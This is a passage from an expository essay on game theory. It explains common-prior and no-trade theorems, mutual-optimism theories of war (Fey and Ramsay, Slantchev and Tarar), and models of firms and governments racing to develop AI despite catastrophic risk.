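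But one acceptance from each side may not reveal enough information. Milgrom and Stokey describe a one-dollar bet between two people who get partial information about a signal that ranges from 1 to 5.

| Signal | Probability of the signal | Chance that player 1 wins the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Player 1's groups are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and player 2's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. If the signal is 3, each puts their own chance of winning at 2/3. Each also knows that the other wants the bet. Player 1 thinks the signal is 3 or 4, and in either case player 2 would want the bet on his own information. She therefore seems to learn nothing from his acceptance, and he seems to learn nothing from hers.

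The bet is still a bad idea for both of them. If the signal were 4, player 2 would think it was 4 or 5. Player 1 would refuse at 5, so the bet would go ahead only at 4. Player 2 has just a 25 percent chance of winning there, so he should refuse. Player 1 can follow this reasoning and conclude that he will accept only at 3, where the bet is even and she has nothing to gain.

An onlooker's correct report that both rivals wanted the bet, and that both knew this, is no evidence against a common prior. Lipman (2003) shows that, for any finite number of layers of beliefs about beliefs, some finite model with a common prior reproduces the rivals' beliefs through all those layers, as long as their priors rule out the same states. The rivals' desire to bet can therefore refute a common prior only if it is common knowledge at every layer.

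Trade between people with a common prior can be blocked by assuming either common knowledge or Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each trader's plan is the best reply to the others' plans. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* notes that this blocks trade when traders dislike risk and no deal would have benefited them all at the start. The result matters when rivals act without announcing anything, but it requires each to anticipate the other's plans correctly.

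### The converse

If there are finitely many states and the players have no common prior, they can always find a bet from which they all expect to gain, whatever each has learned. A bet here is a set of payments among the players that add up to zero in every state, and the players are assumed to care only about the expected amount. Samet (1998) gives a short geometric proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*.

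With three states, any assignment of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners are the states. Each of a player's groups gives her one possible present belief, which is a point in this triangle. Her prior must be the average of these points, weighted by how likely she is to come to hold each belief. Her possible priors therefore fill the figure that has these points as its corners. A common prior is a point that lies in every player's figure.

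If two players' figures do not meet, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a list of payments, one for each state, whose expected value is positive everywhere in player 1's figure and negative everywhere in player 2's. If player 2 pays player 1 these amounts, both expect to gain in every state, so it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. For more than two players, Samet extends the theorem to find a list of payments for each player, with the lists adding up to zero in every state.

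In the three-state example, player 1's figure is a line from corner c to the middle of the opposite side, and player 2's is a line from corner a to the middle of the side opposite that. They cross at the centre of the triangle, where each state has a probability of one third. If the players held other beliefs, the lines would end elsewhere on the sides but would still cross, so players with these partitions always have a common prior. In *How Common Are Common Priors?*, Hellman and Samet prove that the same is true whenever splitting any group further would break the common-knowledge event into pieces. With any other partitions that leave all the states in one such event, beliefs that have a common prior are rare in the sense that they form a nowhere dense set, so every region of possible beliefs contains a smaller region where no beliefs have a common prior.

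A case with no common prior needs slightly richer information. Suppose two laboratories each run a private test that goes well or badly. Whatever its own result, the first laboratory thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other's result was the same. The second thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it was different. *From posteriors to priors via cycles* (Rodrigues-Neto, 2009) provides a check for such cases, which multiplies the odds around a loop of states. With the first laboratory's result listed first, a common prior would have to make good-good four times as likely as good-bad, to fit the first laboratory's beliefs, and good-bad four times as likely as bad-bad, to fit the second's. It would also have to make bad-bad four times as likely as bad-good, and bad-good four times as likely as good-good. Good-good would then be 256 times as likely as itself, so no common prior exists.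 Both laboratories would be tempted by a bet in which the second pays the first a dollar if the results match and receives a dollar if they differ, because each expects to gain 60 cents.

Suppose instead that each laboratory gives an 80 percent chance that the other's test went badly, whatever the result of its own. These beliefs are consistent with a common prior under which each test fails 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, even though they look like disdain for a rival. Rodrigues-Neto proves that a common prior exists in every two-player case where each player's beliefs about the other's information do not depend on her own information, provided that their pooled information identifies the state.

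The converse guarantees only that rivals without a common prior will all find some bet attractive, which need not be a race. The laboratories that disagree about whether their results match may not want to race each other, particularly if each would lose 100 in a disaster. Rivals who prefer a mutual pause may therefore still lack a common prior.

In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Morris (2020) recalls proving the finite result in his 1991 thesis and publishing it in 1994 as part of a lemma in an appendix. He credits Nau and McCardle with an implicit version from 1990. The exact conditions vary slightly between versions. In Morris's version, a bet is acceptable if nobody ever expects to lose by it and at least one person sometimes expects to gain. No such bet exists exactly when there is a common prior that gives every possible piece of private information a positive probability.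 Samet's version requires everyone to expect a strict gain in every state, so it allows the common prior to give some pieces of information zero probability.

With infinitely many states, the converse does not always hold. Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, proves it under a compactness condition, a technical limit on how the states can spread out, and gives an example where it fails without that condition. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, extend Morris's version to infinite spaces, but only by replacing the common prior with a more abstract condition. They construct two cases in which the players have exactly one common prior, the same in both, but an acceptable bet exists in only one. The shared prior alone therefore does not determine whether people will bet. These complications do not arise when an onlooker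 can describe a race with a finite list of outcomes and signals.

### Must rational people share a prior?

If rational people must share a prior, then proving that rivals lack one proves that they have made a mistake. Aumann attributes this requirement to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. People's probabilities should then differ only if they have learned different things.

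Aumann recognises that his theorem could count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do openly disagree about probabilities. He doesn't think this is conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in their estimates, like those the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had documented. If those suspicions are right, two rivals could share a prior and still openly disagree because at least one of them handled the evidence badly.

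Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asks why economists accept that utilities differ from person to person but rarely accept that probabilities do, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each individual. Savage's rules do not justify assuming a common prior, because they do not determine what probabilities each person holds.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) questions what a prior is in these models. If the states only record what people now believe about the world and about each other, then the earlier stage at which they held a prior is meaningless, and so is the assumption that they shared it. One can instead treat the earlier stage as real, but Gul argues that this departs from the Bayesian outlook that was supposed to justify the assumption. The objection has some force for rival governments, which never met at a time when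 neither had learned anything.

The converse theorem offers a partial reply, since it characterises a common prior entirely through present beliefs. According to Morris, this was Feinberg's purpose. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, also look for a meaning that doesn't require an earlier stage. Hellman and Pintér prefer the term "consistency of beliefs" to "common prior". On this reading, the claim that two rivals have no common prior is about their present beliefs, not their history. It means that those beliefs do not fit together, and that a bookmaker could offer the rivals a bet that both would always want.

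Hanson (2001) argues in *Why Common Priors* that two people who reason by Bayes' rule must have the same prior if both believe that whatever produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's. A general who is more optimistic than his opponent, with no evidence to explain it, would therefore have to deny that their upbringing and training were just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior. He may be able to defend that, but it is a claim about the world that could be wrong, so he can't dismiss the difference as a matter of taste.

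The lack of a common prior probably doesn't by itself mean that any of the rivals is irrational. But it does show that private information, the most defensible reason for them to disagree, cannot explain the whole disagreement.

### What an onlooker has to establish

An onlooker needs to know two rivals' payoffs before concluding from their agreement to race that they have no common prior. The onlooker must know the payoffs well enough to find weights that make the total gain zero or less. A mistake about the stakes can make the inference wrong. In the worked example with an agreed 5 percent risk, an onlooker who believes both sides have stakes of 10 would conclude that they have no common prior. But if the second side secretly values winning at 40, both can want to race while agreeing on the odds, and the conclusion is false.

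Both sides must also make their willingness to race public, through something like a joint declaration, and both must still want the race after hearing it and thinking through what it reveals. The five-signal bet shows that it would not be enough for each side to spy accurately on the other.

The players must also mean what they declare. In state a of the three-state example, player 2 might accept a deal knowing that he will lose 3, if he expects that he can back out later or hopes to frighten player 1 into offering better terms. If she thinks he might be bluffing, his acceptance no longer rules out state a, and she may reasonably stay in the deal. It is then common knowledge that both accepted, but not that both expect to gain.

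The argument also requires that each side prefer racing to a mutual pause that it could actually have. A side that expects to lose by racing may still prefer it to letting its rival race alone. If those are the only options, both sides will openly join the race even if their beliefs don't conflict.

Finally, the proof requires that neither side be certain of something false. The theorems are about knowledge, and nobody can know a falsehood, but Collins points out that people are often certain of things that are false. He considers two people with the same prior over three equally likely states. One learns nothing. The other becomes certain that the third state is impossible, even if it is the true one. They then give the third state probabilities of 1/3 and zero, and each is sure of what the other thinks, of what the other thinks they think, and so on. Suppose the second person offers to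 pay the first 3 in the third state in return for 1 in either of the others. The first expects to gain 1/3 and the second expects to gain 1, and discussion will not change either's mind. Collins proves that their probabilities must again agree if each person's prior gives zero probability to their own future false certainties, but he doubts that people should be so confident in themselves. Two rivals with the same prior could therefore publicly, sincerely and persistently agree to race because one of them completely trusted a false intelligence report.

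## Can mutual optimism make rational rivals fight?

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept by settling first, so two rational rivals should be able to find terms that both prefer to fighting. In *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that when rivals fight instead, it is usually because they have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power", so each demands more than the other will concede. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) calls this one of the most widely accepted explanations of war.

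### When optimism leaves nothing to agree on

Suppose two sides can either divide a prize worth 1 or fight over it. The winner of a war takes the whole prize, and fighting costs the two sides c₁ and c₂. If the first side puts its chance of winning at p₁, it expects p₁ − c₁ from war and won't settle for less. The second side won't settle for less than p₂ − c₂. If they agree on the odds, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and the two minimum demands add up to less than the prize, so some division is better than war for both. No division satisfies both when

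p₁ + p₂ − 1 > c₁ + c₂.

The left-hand side is the amount by which the sum of the two sides' estimated chances of winning exceeds 1. Mutual optimism therefore rules out a settlement only if this excess is greater than the joint cost of fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. If both put their chance of winning at 55 percent, each demands at least 0.45, which leaves 0.1 to spare. If both put it at 70 percent, each demands at least 0.6, and together the demands come to 1.2, more than the whole prize.

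The duel is equivalent to a fight over a prize that the two men would otherwise share equally, in which each man loses the equivalent of one third of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. A man wants to fight if p − 1/3 is above 1/2, where p is his chance of winning, so p must again be above 5/6. The worked race with an agreed 5 percent risk of disaster is equivalent to a similar fight in which each side loses about 0.105 of the prize.

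### What a willing opponent reveals

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational leaders with a common prior could not keep such high estimates right up to the start of a war. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own result, and say at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1, or neither wins anything if they tie. Each also pays a cost of less than 1/6, whatever the result. If either declines, both get zero.

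Suppose Alice rolls a 4 and considers only her own die. She has three chances in six of winning and two in six of losing, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the cost and wants to play. The same reasoning leads Bob to play with a 4 or more. But Alice's decision matters only if Bob agrees to play, which means his number is at least 4. Her 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should decline. Once both players see that neither will play with a 4, a 5 can also only tie or lose. That leaves the 6s, which can only tie with each other, and a tie isn't worth the cost, so even a player who rolls a 6 and at first saw a five in six chance of winning should decline.

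Fey and Ramsay then prove a general theorem. They want to isolate optimism from other causes of war, so they choose assumptions under which war should occur only if both sides expect to gain from it:

- Both sides know that war is costly and that a settlement would avoid the waste.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm.
- Either side can obtain the settlement, even if the other stands firm, and its terms do not depend on who asked for it.

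Each side may have private information about who would win, what the war would cost and what the settlement would bring, but the outbreak of war is public. If the two sides have a common prior and reason correctly from what they know, they do not fight in any equilibrium.

War is public, so it is common knowledge whenever it occurs, and the averaging argument from the earlier result about races applies. Averaged over all the states in which war breaks out, the two sides' chances of winning must therefore sum to at least the total of their settlement shares and their costs. But the chances and the shares each sum to 1, and the costs are positive, so this is impossible.

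Unlike the basic no-trade theorem, this result does not need a fixed status quo, because the value of peace can be as uncertain as the value of war. It also holds whether the sides choose at the same time or in turn. Fey and Ramsay compare the situation to two countries that have a hotline and know they are about to fight. At least one would want to call with a proposal that the other would accept.

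### Leaders who miss the inference

The theorem also holds when leaders make some kinds of reasoning errors. Suppose a leader always receives a report when the enemy has a new weapon. If no report arrives, she should conclude that there is no new weapon, but she may be too busy to notice that none came. Fey and Ramsay allow for this kind of inattention and for leaders who ignore bad news, on two conditions. Leaders must never rule out the true state of the world, and any two sets of states that a leader might consider possible must either not overlap or have one inside the other.

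A variant of one of their examples shows why the second condition matters. Country 1 would win a war in state b but lose in states a and c. The prior probability is 3/7 for b and 2/7 each for a and c. Country 2 cannot tell the three states apart, so it puts its chance of winning at 4/7. In state b, Country 1 knows the state. In state a it thinks the state may be a or b, and in state c it thinks the state may be b or c. It fails to reason that it would have recognised b, and so that the state can't be b. It therefore gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning in the two states where it is certain to lose. If the alternative to war is an even split of a prize worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, both countries want to fight in all three states.

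*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes another mistake that makes war look better than it is. Suppose each of two countries has either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and knows only its own wealth. The winner of a war gets the wealth of both, less a cost of 0.5, and the loser gets nothing. Equally wealthy countries have even odds, and a rich country beats a poor one 90 percent of the time. A rich country should expect 9.15 from war, so it should prefer to keep its 10 in peace. But if it multiplies its average chance of winning, 70 percent, by the average prize, 14.5, it gets 10.15 and prefers war. It has overlooked that the prize is larger when the opponent is harder to beat. Experiments, including war games, could show how often people make such mistakes.

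Fey and Ramsay also say that their result extends to rivals with different priors, which seems to contradict the duel. They show that a finite game between rational players with different priors can be turned into one in which players share a prior but process information badly, without changing which actions are best. The conversion also works in the other direction. Rivals with different priors will therefore avoid war if the difference between their priors corresponds to a mistake that the theorem allows. Fey and Ramsay accept that some pairs of priors that differ in other ways do lead to war.

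The duel is such a case. Suppose neither man has any private information, and each has always thought himself 90 percent likely to win. Fey and Ramsay's method gives them a common prior by making two copies of every state, one for each man, and having each man consider only his own copies. One of the men has therefore always ruled out the true copy, so the theorem does not apply. Neither man learns anything from his opponent's willingness to fight, because he already knew that his opponent was confident and doesn't regard that confidence as evidence.

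This limits the theorem's use in explaining historical wars. Fey and Ramsay suggest that it is a reason to reconsider the view that Germany went to war in 1914 because its leaders were optimistic. They point to the German general Moltke, who expected to fight Russia soon and thought Germany would do better if it struck first. That may be the better explanation, but the theorem gives little reason to prefer it, because historians still have to find out whether Europe's leaders had a common prior and reasoned correctly.

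### Who can impose peace?

In the abstract of *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar accept that the theorem is mathematically correct but object to two of its assumptions: that either side can bring about peace on its own, and that the terms of peace do not depend on how the sides behave.

Slantchev and Tarar test the first assumption on two countries that have even odds of winning and face a cost of 1/4 each, so that war is worth 1/4 to both. The available settlement gives the first country 4/5 and the second 1/5. Both countries know all of this, and the second would rather fight. Yet in Fey and Ramsay's setting there is no war, because the first country can choose the settlement and the second must accept it. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the peace in such models comes from this power to impose terms and has nothing to do with information. Unlike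 a trader, who can decline a trade and keep what he has, a country that refuses to fight may have to offer its rival something to prevent an attack.

In their own model, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak, and war follows if the opponent refuses. Suppose a strong opponent would win 70 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. The opponent has so little of the prize now that it would rather fight than keep the status quo. A strong opponent will accept an offer of at least 0.6, and a weak one will accept at least 0.2.

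If the first side offers 0.6, it guarantees peace and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the opponent is weak, but a strong opponent fights, and war is worth only 0.2 to the first side. The low offer is therefore better if the probability that the opponent is strong is below 2/3. Suppose this probability is 60 percent. The first side then makes the low offer because it expects 0.44 from it, and the chance of war is 60 percent. Slantchev and Tarar call the first side optimistic whenever its belief leads it to make the low offer, and the opponent optimistic when it is strong. In their model, war occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

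The first side's optimism is modest in this example. It thinks its opponent is probably strong and puts its own chance of winning at 46 percent. A strong opponent puts its own chance at 70 percent, so the two estimates add up to 116 percent, less than the 120 percent needed to rule out a settlement. Both sides would prefer giving the opponent 0.62 of the prize to fighting. The first side offers less because it is gambling that the opponent is weak. Once the opponent refuses, the first side knows the opponent is strong and lowers its estimate of its own chance to 30 percent, so the two sides agree on the odds by the time they fight.

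Fey and Ramsay take this as evidence that the optimism has disappeared by the eve of war and that only the rule against a second offer prevents a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with more than two types of opponent, one refusal may not be enough to remove the optimism. In their example, the opponent is equally likely to be weak, moderate or strong, with a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of winning and the same costs. The first side starts with an offer that only a weak opponent would accept. After a refusal, it would still rather risk war by making an offer that a strong opponent would reject.

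They also consider what would happen if the first side could always reopen talks after a refusal, as with the hot line. That side would never need to concede anything, because its opponent could not start a war without its consent. The status quo would last forever, even if everyone knew that the opponent was strong and would rather fight. This is a good reason to doubt that a hot line always leads to an acceptable offer.

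Bluffing also weakens the inference that stops Alice and Bob from playing. In the dice game, a player with a low number has no reason to pretend he wants to play. But in a crisis, a weak country may act willing to fight in the hope of better terms, so its opponent cannot conclude from a show of willingness that the country is strong.

According to Slantchev and Tarar, sufficiently optimistic sides can go to war if either assumption is relaxed. Fey and Ramsay had already pointed out that relaxing the second can lead to war even without optimism. Suppose two countries have even odds of winning, and a country that stands firm while the other negotiates gets the whole prize. If both negotiate, they split it equally, and if both stand firm, they fight at a cost to each of less than half the prize. Each does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so they fight even though they agree about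 everything. The duel would be similar if a man who backed down alone were branded a coward.

### Wars that one side can start

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) describe their earlier setting, in which war requires both sides' consent, as a thought experiment and turn to models in which either side can start a war. In the dice game, Alice's choice matters only if Bob wants to play, and his willingness is bad news about her chances. If either side can start a war, a country's choice matters only if its rival is not going to attack, which may be good news about the country's chances.

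In one of their examples, this good news causes a war that neither side would want based only on its own information. Each country is sound with a probability of 2/3 and otherwise vulnerable. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65 percent of the time, and countries of the same type have even chances. If the prize is worth 1, peace gives each country 0.5, and we can assume that war takes 0.1 from each. A sound country puts its chance of winning at 55 percent and a vulnerable one at 40 percent, so they expect 0.45 and 0.3 from war, and both would prefer the 0.5 from peace.

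Now suppose each country expects its rival to attack if sound and hold back if vulnerable. A sound rival will start a war whatever the country does, so the country's decision matters only if the rival is vulnerable. In that case, a sound country expects 0.55 from attacking, so it attacks, while a vulnerable country expects only 0.4 and holds back. War therefore breaks out in eight cases out of nine, including those where one side is sound and the other vulnerable, even though their estimates then add up to only 95 percent. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone stays at peace, so whether the countries fight depends on what they expect of each other.

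The opposite can happen too. In another example, some countries have poison gas, some have only gas masks, and some have neither. A country with gas wins 90 percent of the time against one with neither but only 30 percent of the time against one with masks, and all other matches are even. If the three types are equally likely, countries with gas and countries with masks each put their chance of winning at about 57 percent. If fighting does little enough damage, both would rather fight than split the prize equally. But the game has only one equilibrium, in which only countries with gas attack. A country with masks knows that a rival with gas will attack anyway, so its own choice matters only if its rival has no gas, and the odds are then even. Two countries with masks therefore stay at peace even though both were optimistic. A country with gas attacks one with neither, even though the country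 with neither was pessimistic.

Fey and Ramsay prove two general results for this kind of war when peace has fixed terms, covering equilibria in which countries do not choose at random. If at least one side would sometimes expect, on its own information, to do better in war than in peace, there must be some chance of war. Whenever war is possible, it must sometimes occur when at least one side does not expect this. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light may be on when both are in, but either could have switched it on alone.

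Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, return to wars that follow a rejected offer. They try several definitions of mutual optimism and find that under none of them is it both necessary and sufficient for war, and under some it is neither. In one example, each side's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first side's chance of winning is one half plus a quarter of the difference in strength. If war costs each side 0.1, the sides' estimates of their own chances leave no acceptable settlement only when their strengths add up to more than 1.8, which happens 2 percent of the time. War occurs for a much wider range of strengths, because a strong side makes tough demands to distinguish itself from weaker ones. At strengths of 0.95 and 0.075, the sides settle even though their estimates add up to slightly more than 1.

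They also criticise Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism as circular, because it counts the first side as optimistic exactly when that side makes the risky offer. As the first side becomes more confident that its opponent is weak, it keeps making that offer, but the chance of war falls because a strong opponent becomes less likely. They show that the exact match between optimism and war breaks down if the second side is even slightly uncertain about the first. This seems less damaging, because the extra wars become rarer as that uncertainty shrinks, and optimism can contribute to many wars without being present in all of them. But since optimism isn't necessary for war in these models, we can't infer that two sides have conflicting beliefs from the fact that they are fighting.

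### Contests by consent and contests that one side can impose

An onlooker who sees two rivals go ahead with a contest should therefore ask what would have happened if one had refused. If either side could have vetoed the contest, both must have preferred it to the alternative. The duel meets this condition if either man can go home without penalty. When such a contest also wastes some of what is at stake, a shared belief about the odds cannot explain why both agreed to it. Private information cannot explain it either if it is common knowledge that both men prefer to fight.

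Two governments could create such a veto by agreeing to a moratorium that ends only if both vote to end it. Suppose they face the same stakes as in the worked example of the race, and both openly estimate the risk of disaster at 5 percent. If both sincerely vote to race, they must disagree about who will win.

Without such a moratorium, either side can usually start the race alone. Suppose both sides agree that the first has an 80 percent chance of winning. At a 5 percent risk, the first side expects 2.22 from the race, so it starts. The second expects −4.62 if it joins and −6.9 if it lets the first race alone, so it joins. Both sides end up racing even though they agree about the odds and the second would have much preferred a mutual pause.

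## Does racing show that rivals prefer a race to a mutual pause?

When a side joins a race that its rival will run anyway, it shows only that it prefers racing to pausing alone. Its choice doesn't show whether it would prefer a mutual pause to a race, because the rival hasn't offered one.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. The fact that they are playing chess doesn't show that chess is the way to win. She thinks people make a similar mistake about AI when they see developers hurrying and conclude that hurrying serves the developers' interests. People who draw this conclusion then argue that the stakes justify great harm to others, and that trying to coordinate with rivals is hopeless.

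### Four outcomes and three games

If each of two sides either races or pauses, a side can end up racing alone, pausing together with its rival, racing against it, or pausing alone. Game theorists classify such games by how the players rank these outcomes. From best to worst, the rankings that matter most here are:

- Prisoner's dilemma: race alone, both pause, both race, pause alone.
- Stag hunt: both pause, race alone, both race, pause alone.
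- Deadlock: race alone, both race, both pause, pause alone.

The sides prefer the race to a mutual pause only in a deadlock. But they can end up racing in any of these games, because pausing alone is the worst outcome for a side in all of them. The race in the worked example can be any of the three games, depending on the risk and on what the sides believe about their chances.

| Risk of disaster and beliefs about winning | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
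|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, even odds | 8.9 | 0 | 2.96 | −2.98 | Deadlock |
| 5%, even odds | 4.5 | 0 | −1.2 | −6.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5%, each side puts its own chance at 80% | 4.5 | 0 | 2.22 | −6.9 | Deadlock |
| 10%, even odds | −1 | 0 | −6.4 | −11.8 | Stag hunt |

A side that races alone has nobody to beat, so beliefs about who will win affect only the value of racing together. At a 5 percent risk, raising each side's estimate of its own chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent turns a prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock. The two sides can also rank the outcomes differently. If both accept that the first side has an 80 percent chance of winning, the first prefers a race to a mutual pause, as in a deadlock, while the second prefers the pause, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

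Once the risk exceeds W/(W + D), or about 9.1 percent, even a side certain of winning would prefer a mutual pause, so the race is a stag hunt whatever chance of winning, short of certainty, each side gives itself. Below 3.8 percent, the race is a deadlock even if both sides put their chances of winning at 50 percent, so a deadlock doesn't prove that their beliefs conflict.

The agreement rivals need depends on which of these games they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that trusted its rival to pause would still race, because it would get 4.5 instead of zero. An agreement therefore has to include penalties for cheating. In the stag hunt, a side wants to pause if it is sure enough that its rival will. At a 10 percent risk, a side that pauses instead of racing gains 1 if its rival also pauses and loses 5.4 if its rival races, so it needs to be at least 84 percent sure that its rival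 will pause. At a 20 percent risk, it gains 12 or loses 4.8, so it needs to be only 29 percent sure. If the sides are in a deadlock because both are overconfident, neither will want even a perfectly enforced pause.

The argument so far assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but in the earlier example a second racer raised the risk from 1 percent to 10 percent. In that example, a side gets 8.9 from racing alone, 0 from a mutual pause, −2.98 from pausing alone and −6.4 from racing together. Game theorists call a game with this ranking "chicken". If both sides race, each does worse than it would have by giving way. They may both race because each expects the other to back down, and a side can expect that without thinking it would win a race.

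### Why firms that agree may still not stop

Two rivals can agree on the danger and on what each stands to gain, and still race until disaster strikes. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, there is a known risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

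If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point the technology becomes so dangerous that a firm wouldn't go on even if its rival's technology stopped advancing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes any further.

Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In one of their examples, a race that continues brings disaster after one unit of time on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profits, racing forever against a rival that has stopped about 1.7 times, racing forever together about 1.2 times, and stopping while the rival races forever about 0.7 times. This is the payoff ranking of a stag hunt. If the average delay is longer than 15 units, racing forever is an equilibrium. If it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium unless disaster comes first, but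 each may hold out for a while in the hope that the other will stop first.

A delay of 15 units is 15 times the average time until disaster. A firm that stops gives up so little, and gains so much if its rival follows, that stopping is worthwhile even if the rival has only a small chance of noticing in time. At least with these numbers, slowness in noticing that a rival has stopped seems unlikely to be the reason firms would race until disaster.

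Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, whatever it sees. In the same example, with an average delay of 2 units, neither firm stops in any equilibrium and disaster is certain if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17 percent, they have a good chance of stopping. At 50 percent, the probability that they race forever is at most about 4 percent.

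Better monitoring can prevent a mutual pause. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay in learning whether a rival has stopped is longer than about 2.3 units, rational firms can both stop at an agreed moment. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the delay is below about 0.6 units, a firm does better to stop first and hope that its rival will follow.

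A firm that can start again after slowing down is in a safer position. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time. Safety research in the model advances at a steady rate, and disaster threatens only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Firms that "pace" keep level with safety research, so they continue to develop without risk.

In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the top speed of development, and racing together instead of pacing adds 0.5 to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If racing brings disaster at a rate below 0.5, both firms do better by racing, so they are in a deadlock even though they agree about everything. The disaster rate here is a constant equivalent to the actual risk, which grows during the race.

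If the rate is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. At a rate of 0.9, for example, a firm with a small lead could hold back until its rival catches up and then race. Relative to its initial profits, this is worth 0.3396, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the firm races even though the difference is only about 1.5 percent. Above a rate of 1, a leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

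Firms can also race in secret, because their internal models may be well ahead of anything they have released. With the same growth and discount rates and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing if the lag between development and release is no more than about 0.61 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09, because a less dangerous race is more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag. In this model, unlike their earlier one, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, probably because a firm that catches its rival cheating can start racing again and no firm suspects its rival of being irrational.

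### Racing for a prize with negative value

Firms may even race when they would be better off if nobody reached the goal. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, reaching AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

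Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. The same is true in the worked race at a 10 percent risk, where racing alone is worth −1 but joining a rival's race is still better than standing aside.

UChicago Harris also reports that a firm might improve matters by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. This would not work in the worked example, because firms there can only race or pause, and a firm's rival would race at a 5 percent risk whatever the firm did. Real developers can slow down by degrees, which leaves more room for one firm's caution to affect another's.

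*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows how one player can determine how fast everyone goes. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning, but the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. A player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all players choose the same level of restriction in any equilibrium where they don't choose at random, even if they value winning very differently.

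Whether rivals can hold to a given level of restrictions depends only on the player most willing to risk a catastrophe to win. If that player has no reason to loosen its restrictions further, nobody else does. Dropping all restrictions is also always an equilibrium.

The size of this effect can be surprising. Set the value of losing at 0, a catastrophe at −1 and winning at v. Suppose there are two players, the risk rises in proportion to x, the looseness of the loosest restrictions, and a player's chance of winning is its own x^a divided by the sum of both players' x^a. A higher a means that a small advantage counts for more. If some restraint is possible, the least risky equilibrium then has a catastrophe probability of

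av / (av + 4 + 2v),

where v belongs to the more reckless player. With a at 3 and v at 0.1 for both players, this is 6.7 percent. If one player's v rises to 0.5, it is 23 percent, although the other player is as cautious as before. Two players moving equally fast may therefore include only one who likes the pace.

In the worked race, winning is 12 better than losing and a disaster is 98 worse than losing, so v is about 0.12. When a is 3, the least risky equilibrium has a risk of about 8 percent. At that risk, with even odds of winning and neither side overconfident, each side expects a payoff of about −4.3, so both would much prefer a mutual pause.

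The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn finds that a race is most dangerous with two players, provided that neither the prize of winning nor anything else leads a player to value victory more than it fears a catastrophe. With many rivals, a slight gain in strength is less likely to decide the contest, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. The findings may differ because safety in Polborn's model doesn't draw on a fixed budget.

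### A race in the laboratory

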